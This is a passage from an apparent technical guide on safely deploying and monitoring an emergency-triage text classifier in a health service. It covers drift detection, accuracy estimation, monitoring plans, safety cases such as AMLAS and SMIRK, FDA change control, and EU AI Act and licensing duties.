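Drift is a change over time in the incoming cases, or in what they mean, that alters accuracy. A drift monitor compares this week's messages with older ones, for example by length, language or the share flagged. It needs no labels, so it can raise an alarm the same day. But a change in the messages doesn't show whether accuracy has fallen. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026), such measures correlate only weakly with losses in performance.

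Several methods estimate a model's accuracy without new labels. Leest and colleagues tested two of them on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, a software fault set the recorded activity of half the users to zero. The two changes look similar in the data, but only the first makes users more likely to leave.

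Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled cases that resemble the new ones, which assumes that the users have changed. Optimal transport matches new cases to old ones and borrows their labels, which assumes that only the recording has changed. The table shows how far each estimate was from the model's true F1 score:

| What changed | Assume accuracy is unchanged | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
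|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The recording | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked only when its assumption was true. When both things had changed, it was better to assume that accuracy had stayed the same. Leest and colleagues propose tracking faults in the data pipeline to separate the two causes, which generally improved the estimates in tests with simulated faults. The health service has a similar problem when messages suddenly get shorter. Patients may be more breathless, or a new form may be cutting off their text. A dated list of every change to the form would help distinguish the two.

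Other methods rely on the classifier's confidence scores. If the scores are calibrated, adding them up across all unflagged messages gives the expected number of misses. For example, 96,130 messages with an average score of 0.00104 would contain about 100 emergencies. But if the classifier gives "talking funny and dropping things" a score of 0.001, that message adds only 0.001 to the total, even though the woman is having a stroke. So the estimate leaves out the confident misses that audits also struggle to find.

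*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, a tool for estimating a model's performance. MOVAL corrects overconfidence separately for each class, because rare classes distort a single correction for all cases. The paper reports accurate estimates under a range of changes in the data. The correction can still fail if a new kind of emergency gets low scores and no earlier labelled case would have revealed this.

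*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) covers a narrower task, estimating a new base rate from unlabelled cases. This could help the service plan staffing in flu season. The method assumes that emergencies still look the way they did before, so it would probably count an unfamiliar kind of emergency as harmless.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports error estimates that stayed stable as the mix of the detector's outputs changed. The method uses the mix of labels in the training data as a fixed reference, which could be a poor one for a classifier trained on equal numbers of emergencies and harmless messages.

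A drift alarm or a low accuracy estimate is a good reason to run an extra audit, but regular audits should continue even when the drift monitor raises no alarm.

### When the response changes the outcome

A correct alarm can look false afterward if acting on it prevented the harm. For example, a man writes about chest pain, the classifier flags his message, and an ambulance crew treats him before his heart stops. He goes home the next day, and his record looks as if he was never in danger. If the developer retrains the model on such outcomes, it learns that chest pain is harmless. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses a numerical example to show the bias that this kind of retraining introduces.

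Automatic replies can also hide misses. If a reply tells a woman having a small stroke to rest, she may stay at home and not appear in the hospital records that the service searches.

One remedy is a hold-out group, whose care doesn't depend on the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes such groups but notes that they can be hard to set up in medicine. It would be wrong to withhold flags from patients with emergencies just to get clean data. More safely, the health service could have nurses read a random 2% of the unflagged messages before any reply goes out. That is about 1,920 messages, or 160 hours of work, a month, and it would catch about two of the 100 misses in time to help the patients. The nurses' judgements would also provide labels unaffected by automatic replies.

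*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether acting on a model's output changes outcomes, and outlines how to repeat it during monitoring. As with test labels, outcomes may be used in retraining to add emergency labels but never to remove them.

### A monitoring plan

The service needs to write down its limits and responses before launch, in addition to any monitoring the law requires. In *ARC-2*, a company's proposal for supervising robots, Eide and Holt (2026) suggest that an alarm that is often false should trigger a response that causes little disruption, while a clear breach of safety should stop the system at once. They haven't shown that their framework prevents accidents, but this principle makes sense for the health service too.

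| Measure | How often | Limit | Who acts | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test messages through the live system | Every five minutes | Two failures in a row | Software, then the engineer on duty | Automatic replies stop everywhere |
| Hashes of the approved files | At every start and once a day | Any mismatch | Software, then the engineer on duty | Automatic replies stop everywhere |
| Flags that nobody has opened | All the time | Five minutes | Shift supervisor | Another dispatcher takes over the flag |
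| Share of messages flagged, by region | Daily | Outside the usual range for that weekday | Data analyst | Extra audit within a week |
| Confirmed misses, by region | Monthly | The control chart limits | Clinical safety lead | Automatic replies stop in that region |
| Estimated misses in total | Monthly | More than 25 | Clinical safety lead | Automatic replies stop everywhere |
| A miss followed by death or serious harm | On every report | One | Clinical safety lead | Review the same day, and stop the replies if others may be at risk |

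When automatic replies stop, nurses read every message and the classifier can still move urgent ones up the queue, unless the classifier itself is faulty. Any shift supervisor should be able to stop the replies without asking permission. Restarting them should require the clinical safety lead's signature and a written explanation of what went wrong. The service also has to practise switching to nurses, including finding enough of them at short notice.

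For each miss, staff should record the message, its score and threshold, the version's hash, what the patient was told, how the miss was discovered and what happened to the patient. Eide and Holt recommend a log that nobody can alter, kept separate from the current assessment of the system, which may change as people learn more. They also want every confirmed failure to become a mandatory case in later tests. In the health service, these cases should go with the difficult messages that testers write, not in the random test set.

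### Which changes need which tests

| Change | Tests before release |
|---|---|
| New weights or a new prompt | The full test on 471 new emergencies, the regional tests, a case-by-case comparison with the old version and a silent trial |
| New compression, inference engine or hardware | A newly chosen threshold and a comparison on stored emergencies, followed by the full test if scores differ by more than the usual noise |
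| Lower threshold | A count of the extra flags and a check that dispatchers can open them in time |
| Higher threshold | The full test and the regional tests, since misses can only increase |
| Update to the surrounding software | Messages with recorded scores and test messages through the whole system |
| New region or language | A silent trial and a test on that region's own emergencies |
| New message form | A silent trial with the new form, then the full test on messages written in it |

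Monitoring can supply confirmed emergencies as cases for these tests, but they mustn't come only from messages the current version flagged. The current version has caught every emergency in such a set, so a new version can at best match its score, even if it is better overall.

Urgent fixes need a shorter testing process. If the classifier has missed three carbon monoxide poisonings in a week, a written rule that flags messages like "the heater smells and we all have headaches" can go live the same day, after a quick count of how many old messages it would have flagged. A retrained model can wait until it has been through the full test.

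### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect safety. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA approves certain future changes in advance, along with the method for testing them. According to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency authorised the first such plans as early as 2020. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022.

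The details are in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- a description of each planned change, including whether it applies everywhere or only at certain sites
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all of them together

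One of the FDA's invented examples resembles the health service's problem. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The manufacturer's plan allows it to release the update without asking the FDA again if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original version's. In a second scenario, the retrained model predicts instability before it begins. The manufacturer must make a new submission before advertising this, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

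The guidance calls for comparisons with both the original version and the latest one, so that small losses can't add up over several updates. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer can't resolve the cause, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if the cause is unrelated to the plan. That is fair if a server crashed during the test, but a manufacturer that looks hard enough for unrelated causes gets extra chances to pass. Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also explain how it will avoid learning too much about test data it reuses, and whether it can return to an earlier version.

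For the health service, a plan might allow retraining every three months on newly labelled messages. Each new version would have to pass the full test and the regional tests, with a miss rate at most 0.5 percentage points above the original or the current version's. Moving from sorting the queue to sending automatic replies would fall outside the plan, whatever the test results. The guidance isn't binding and is meant for manufacturers seeking authorisation, so it serves only as a model here.

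In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It lists possible checks after release, such as regular retests on benchmarks, clinicians' reviews of samples and monitoring for drift, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). It also asks who should be responsible for these checks, and whether the agency could sometimes accept more uncertainty before release if monitoring afterwards is stronger. The FDA stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a proposed policy.

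That exchange could be reasonable for software whose errors are quick to notice and easy to correct, but it would be a bad one on the islands, where a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 5% could go unnoticed for more than two months even if the service found every miss.

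## Making the safety case and meeting the law

Before it switches on automatic replies, the health service will have test results, file hashes, trial reports and a monitoring plan. A safety case is the written argument that links this evidence to the decision whether to switch them on. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition: an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. According to *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, the practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and new British defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case before approval.

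### Claims, evidence and recorded doubts

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "The classifier misses at most 2.5% of emergencies." The evidence might be that it missed 5 of 471 emergencies in the local test. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim. In this example, the emergencies came from the service's own inbox after training had ended, and a classifier that missed 2.5% of emergencies would miss five or fewer of 471 only about 2% of the time.

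*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases are harder to make for AI. Engineers specify what an aircraft control system will do, but developers discover much of a language model's behavior only after training it. The paper also lists vendors' unannounced updates as a difficulty, but a downloaded model avoids these.

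A good safety case also records the doubts about it, which researchers call defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes evidence that contradicts a claim from a gap between a claim and its evidence. A cluster of missed strokes would contradict the claim that the classifier recognises strokes. Testing the 16-bit model leaves a gap if the service runs the 4-bit one, because the claim may be true but the test doesn't show it.

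They also recommend asking how likely the same evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they describe is

weight = [P(evidence | claim) − P(evidence | counterclaim)] / [P(evidence | claim) + P(evidence | counterclaim)]

Suppose the claim is that the classifier misses 1% of emergencies, and the counterclaim is that it misses 2.5%. The test that allows six misses among 471 emergencies has an 80% chance of passing the better classifier and a 5% chance of passing the worse one, so a pass has a weight of (0.80 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.05), or 0.88. The developer's advertised accuracy of 97% has a weight of about zero, because both classifiers would be 97.0% accurate if 1% of cases were emergencies and specificity were 97%. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer rough judgements of "low", "medium" and "high" to such calculations, because the probabilities are seldom known this well.

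### A short safety case for the health service

Suppose the service has collected its emergencies and the classifier has passed in all five regions. The main claim is that automatic replies to text messages, in the tested languages, will lead to no more than six preventable deaths a year. It rests on seven smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The classifier misses at most 2.5% of emergencies | 5 misses among 471 new emergencies | Clinicians may have labelled some emergencies harmless |
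| 2. It misses at most 5% in every region | No more than 5 misses among 259 emergencies in each | The islands' emergencies cover only five months of the year |
| 3. The server runs the version that passed | Matching hashes and recorded scores | Scores can shift slightly when the server is busy |
| 4. Messages without a score, or outside the written conditions, reach a nurse | The silent trial and the testers' difficult messages | The testers may not have thought of every odd input |
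| 5. Dispatchers open every flag within five minutes | Response times from the trial | The trial didn't include a flu epidemic |
| 6. The service will notice a rise in misses and can return to nurses | Control charts, hospital records and a practice switch | A rise on the islands could take more than two months to show |
| 7. At most one miss in 50 ends in a preventable death | Clinicians' review of old cases | Those patients had not received automatic advice to stay at home |

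The argument is weakest at claim 7. All the testing described so far measures only how often the classifier misses an emergency, not what happens to the patient afterwards. A miss rate of 5 in 471 means about 127 misses a year. If one in 50 is fatal, two or three people die each year. But self-care advice could persuade some patients not to phone an ambulance. If that made one miss in ten fatal, the classifier could pass every test and about 13 people would still die each year, more than twice the limit.

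The list of claims may also be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby want the smaller claims to guarantee the main one, which here requires evidence that the hazard analysis left nothing out. But the analysis missed the risk that an automatic reply could recommend ibuprofen to someone who takes blood thinners. Taking both can cause serious bleeding, so the reply could do harm even if the classifier was right that the message described no emergency.

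*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for each doubt. The form records who raised the doubt, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters, and how the team has dealt with it, including the remaining risk and what would reopen the question. The card for claim 7 could state that two preventable deaths among the first ten confirmed misses would reopen it, because at a rate of one preventable death per 50 misses, that would happen less than 2% of the time. Gohar and colleagues derived the form from 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but have not yet studied whether it helps reviewers find problems.

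### AMLAS

AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages, and each ends with a written argument:

1. **Scope.** The team works out which system hazards the component could contribute to.
2. **Requirements.** It turns "find people who need help now" into something measurable, such as the 2.5% limit.
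3. **Data.** It specifies what the training and test data must contain, then checks that they do.
4. **Learning.** It trains the model and records the choices it made.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on data that had no influence on training.
6. **Deployment.** It puts the model into the full system and tests the two together.

The team often has to return to earlier stages. If verification shows that the classifier misses poisonings, the team may need more data or a different requirement. AMLAS covers only the component, so the team has to take the tolerable number of deaths from the safety work on the whole system. The guidance allows a less demanding requirement where a backup without machine learning shares the work. It also warns that people may rely too much on the component's output.

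AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples before use, so it suits a fine-tuned classifier fairly well. The data stage is difficult because the service can document every fine-tuning example but not the text from which the base model learned. Even if the base model had a safety case, the service couldn't rely on it. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that fine-tuning makes earlier validation obsolete because it changes the weights and therefore the behaviour. The safety argument therefore has to depend heavily on the verification stage.

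### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking case

Few companies publish their safety cases, so the complete, open one for SMIRK is useful even though the system runs in a simulator. SMIRK is a Swedish research system that brakes a car for pedestrians on country roads. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published the software along with all 34 items that AMLAS calls for.

SMIRK's radar finds an object ahead, and a learned model decides from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. On its own, the model made 0.21 false detections per 100 test images within 80 metres, about twice the permitted rate. Roughly half of these were pyramids that it took for pedestrians. The rest were real children whom it had found but outlined too inaccurately for the detection to count. To filter out objects such as the pyramids, the team added a "safety cage", a second model that rejects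 images unlike the training data. The cage rejected every pyramid but also many real pedestrians:

| Errors in the verification images | Model alone | With the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 metres | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 metres | 210 | 2,972 |
| Missed men, at any distance | 54 | 2,600 |
| Missed women, at any distance | 74 | 87 |
| Missed children, at any distance | 4,126 | 4,329 |

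The groups of men, women and children each have about 67,500 images. With the cage, SMIRK missed 3.8% of the men, 0.1% of the women and 6.4% of the children. Most of the children it missed were beyond the 80 metres the team designed it for. SMIRK still met its main limit on misses, 7% within 50 metres, because that limit is an average over all pedestrians. SMIRK missed 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, but they also hardly affected the average because they made up only 0.5% of the images.

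In the full simulation, SMIRK started braking in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car was travelling at 16 metres a second and hit the pedestrian at 15.99. SMIRK still passed that test because its requirement was to begin braking when a collision was imminent. The pedestrian had run towards the car from 20 metres away, so perhaps no system could have prevented the collision. But a requirement about braking is easier to meet than one about injuries. Similarly, the health service could meet a requirement to raise correct flags even if nobody opened them.

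Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator offers little variety, since only what is scripted appears on the road. The objects that SMIRK had to ignore were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids. The researchers also warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle. Their safety case supports a claim about a simulated road, and it took a two-year project to make.

### Confirmation bias and the reply

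People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence in its favour and explain away the rest. The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Hawkins (2025) summarises her objections in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*: safety cases encourage confirmation bias, engineers often write them after the design is finished, and the work can become a paperwork exercise. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that an unbiased safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

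Both sides cite the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* reports that the official inquiry found the use of safety cases contributed majorly to the accident and criticised a "culture of paper safety". Hawkins quotes the inquiry's finding that the aircraft would not have been lost if the team had prepared its safety case with proper skill and care. That finding leaves open whether organisations under commercial pressure can be expected to write good safety cases.

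Hawkins would have the writers challenge each claim before they build on it, instead of waiting for a review at the end. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest writing a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) accepts that developers will argue for their own system and recommends a structured debate in which others try to defeat the argument.

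These are sensible precautions, but there is little evidence that they work. Habli and colleagues, who research safety cases, consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible and say there is poor evidence that safety cases improve safety. They add that the evidence is also poor for most other safety activities, so it is more useful to compare safety cases with the alternatives, such as a detailed standard that tells engineers exactly what to do. The health service doesn't have that option yet, because the ISO/IEC requirements for AI in safety functions are still unpublished.

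The service could ask a clinician from another organisation to write the counter-case. She would need the raw scores, the text of every missed message and a fee that doesn't depend on her conclusion. The service should agree in advance not to launch until it has answered her objections in writing.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. These include classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or medical aid, and triaging emergency patients, according to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services* by EENA, the European association for emergency numbers. The invented service handles messages rather than calls, but it would probably count as an emergency patient triage system.

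A system on the list is not classed as high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions and meets one of several other conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile individuals can't use this exception, according to *High risk AI systems*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A classifier that sends automatic replies clearly influences decisions, and one that only sorts the queue would have difficulty qualifying for the exception, because the order determines who gets help first. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, address such borderline cases.

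The duties most relevant to the tests described so far are these:

| Article | What the Act requires | What it could mean for the service |
|---|---|---|
| 10, data | Data that reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the intended purpose requires | Training and test messages from the islands as well as the city |
| 14, human oversight | People who understand the system's limits, watch for over-reliance and can override or stop it | Trained nurses, and a switch that any shift supervisor can use |
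| 15, accuracy | An appropriate and consistent level of accuracy, with the figures in the instructions for use | The miss rate and false alarms for each region |
| 72, monitoring | A plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Audits of unflagged messages and links to hospital records |

The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but doesn't set a maximum miss rate, so the developer has to justify the rate it accepts, and the safety case is a natural place to do that. Article 14 requires human oversight but doesn't settle how much. If the software sends a patient a reply that no human has read, a supervisor who can switch off the whole system may not be enough. Having nurses approve each reply would be legally safer but would remove the time saving.

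The Act generally lets the developer of an emergency triage system assess its own compliance, without an outside body. This makes confirmation bias more serious, because the people with the most reason to pass the system may be the only ones who examine it before launch. After launch, Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents to the authorities within 15 days, or 10 if somebody has died.

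#### Who counts as the provider

Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. An organisation that only uses a finished system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as following the system's instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it.

Under Article 25, a user becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An organisation that uses a general-purpose chatbot to triage emergencies meets the third condition. The health service downloads a bare model and builds the system itself, so Article 25 may not be needed to make it a provider. If it puts the system into service under its own name, it already meets the Act's basic definition of a provider. It is then also the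 deployer, so it has both sets of duties.

Article 2 of the Act exempts free and open-source AI systems, but not those put on the market or into service as high-risk systems. Under a separate exemption, most developers of open models don't have to write technical documentation for companies that build on their models. The health service therefore has the full duties of a provider but may get less information from the model's developer than a paying customer of a closed model would.

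The position of a hobbyist such as ajvikram is less clear. The Act defines supplying the market as a commercial activity, even when the product is free. Someone who gives away a triage model unconnected to any business may fall outside that definition, in which case a service that uses the model would be the provider.

#### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which National Law Review notes include medical devices. Triage software may fall into both categories, because software with a medical purpose can itself be a medical device.

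Systems already in use before the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A service would gain little by launching in November 2027 to qualify, because it would then have to worry about whether each retraining counted as a significant change. That worry could discourage retraining, which would be especially harmful for a safety-critical classifier.

### Medical-device and federal rules in the United States

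The United States has no general law like the AI Act. According to the National Academies, separate regulators cover cars, aircraft, workplaces and medical devices, and the Trump administration rescinded an earlier executive order that had moved towards general rules. The Academies recommend that manufacturers show a system is safe before it is widely used, instead of leaving regulators to investigate after accidents.

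Under federal law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A classifier that looks for signs of stroke in patients' messages fits that description, but one that sorts reports of fires or air raids doesn't. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals who can review the basis for its advice and don't rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images or signals doesn't qualify.

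The health service's automatic replies wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because they go to patients. Sorting the queue for nurses is closer to qualifying, but a bare score gives a nurse no reasons to review. A system like Noora Health's, which shows the symptoms it found and the rule it applied, would be more likely to qualify. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA also said that software for urgent decisions falls outside the exemption, since a clinician in a hurry is likely to rely on the answer. The agency revised the guidance in January 2026, so a developer should check a product against the current text. If the classifier is a device, the change control plans described earlier are relevant to its updates.

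Federal agencies must follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used in safety-critical functions of emergency services or to diagnose patients. Agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. They had a year to comply and had to stop using any high-impact AI that didn't meet these requirements, unless they had a waiver.

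The federal memorandum covers a veterans' hospital but not a private hospital or a county 911 centre. A local 911 centre could therefore use a fine-tuned model to sort fire calls without meeting the memorandum's requirements or the FDA's device rules, although state law and ordinary liability would still apply.

### Licences, and who answers for a miss

A licence determines what an organisation may do with a model and what it can expect from the developer. The terms differ between families and sometimes between versions:

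| Licence | Warranty | Restrictions relevant to emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, used for many Qwen and Mistral models | None: the model comes "as is" | No ban on particular uses |
| Llama 4 Community License and its use policy | None: the model comes "as is" | Bars uses that risk death or injury, including the operation of critical infrastructure, and unlicensed medical practice |
| Gemma 3 terms and their use policy | None: the model comes "as is" | Bars automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being in fields such as healthcare |

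Meta's terms may not rule out triage, since the policy forbids activities that endanger people and triage is meant to protect them. But an emergency call centre may count as critical infrastructure. Gemma 3's restriction fits the automatic replies more closely. The Llama 4 policy also withholds the licence from companies based in the EU, so a service based there couldn't build on that model. A service should have a lawyer read the terms for the exact version it downloads and keep a copy with the file hashes, because a later version may have different terms.

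Apache 2.0 gives the service the most freedom, but being allowed to use a model in an emergency service doesn't mean it works there. All three licences also include terms meant to exclude the developer's liability to the organisation that downloads the model. Those terms don't determine what the organisation owes its patients, who never agreed to the licence.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It excludes open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the product's defects, including those that came with the free component. A public health service that makes a classifier only for its own patients may fall outside the directive. An injured patient would then probably have to show negligence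 under national law. The service could use the safety case to show that it took reasonable care, or the patient could use it to show that the service launched the classifier even though the weakness that caused the injury had been recorded.

If a contractor did the fine-tuning, the contract can make the contractor responsible for the tests it ran and the data it used. The contract shouldn't make the contractor responsible for the threshold, the staffing or the decision to leave messages unread, because the service controls those. Nurses and dispatchers shouldn't be blamed by default either. A nurse can be responsible for a message she read and misjudged, but not for one the software answered without showing it to her.

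To make someone answerable, a named senior manager should approve and sign the safety case, including the limit of six deaths a year and the doubts that remain. That manager should have the money and authority to keep nurses available if the automatic replies have to stop. If nobody is willing to sign on those terms, the service shouldn't switch the replies on.
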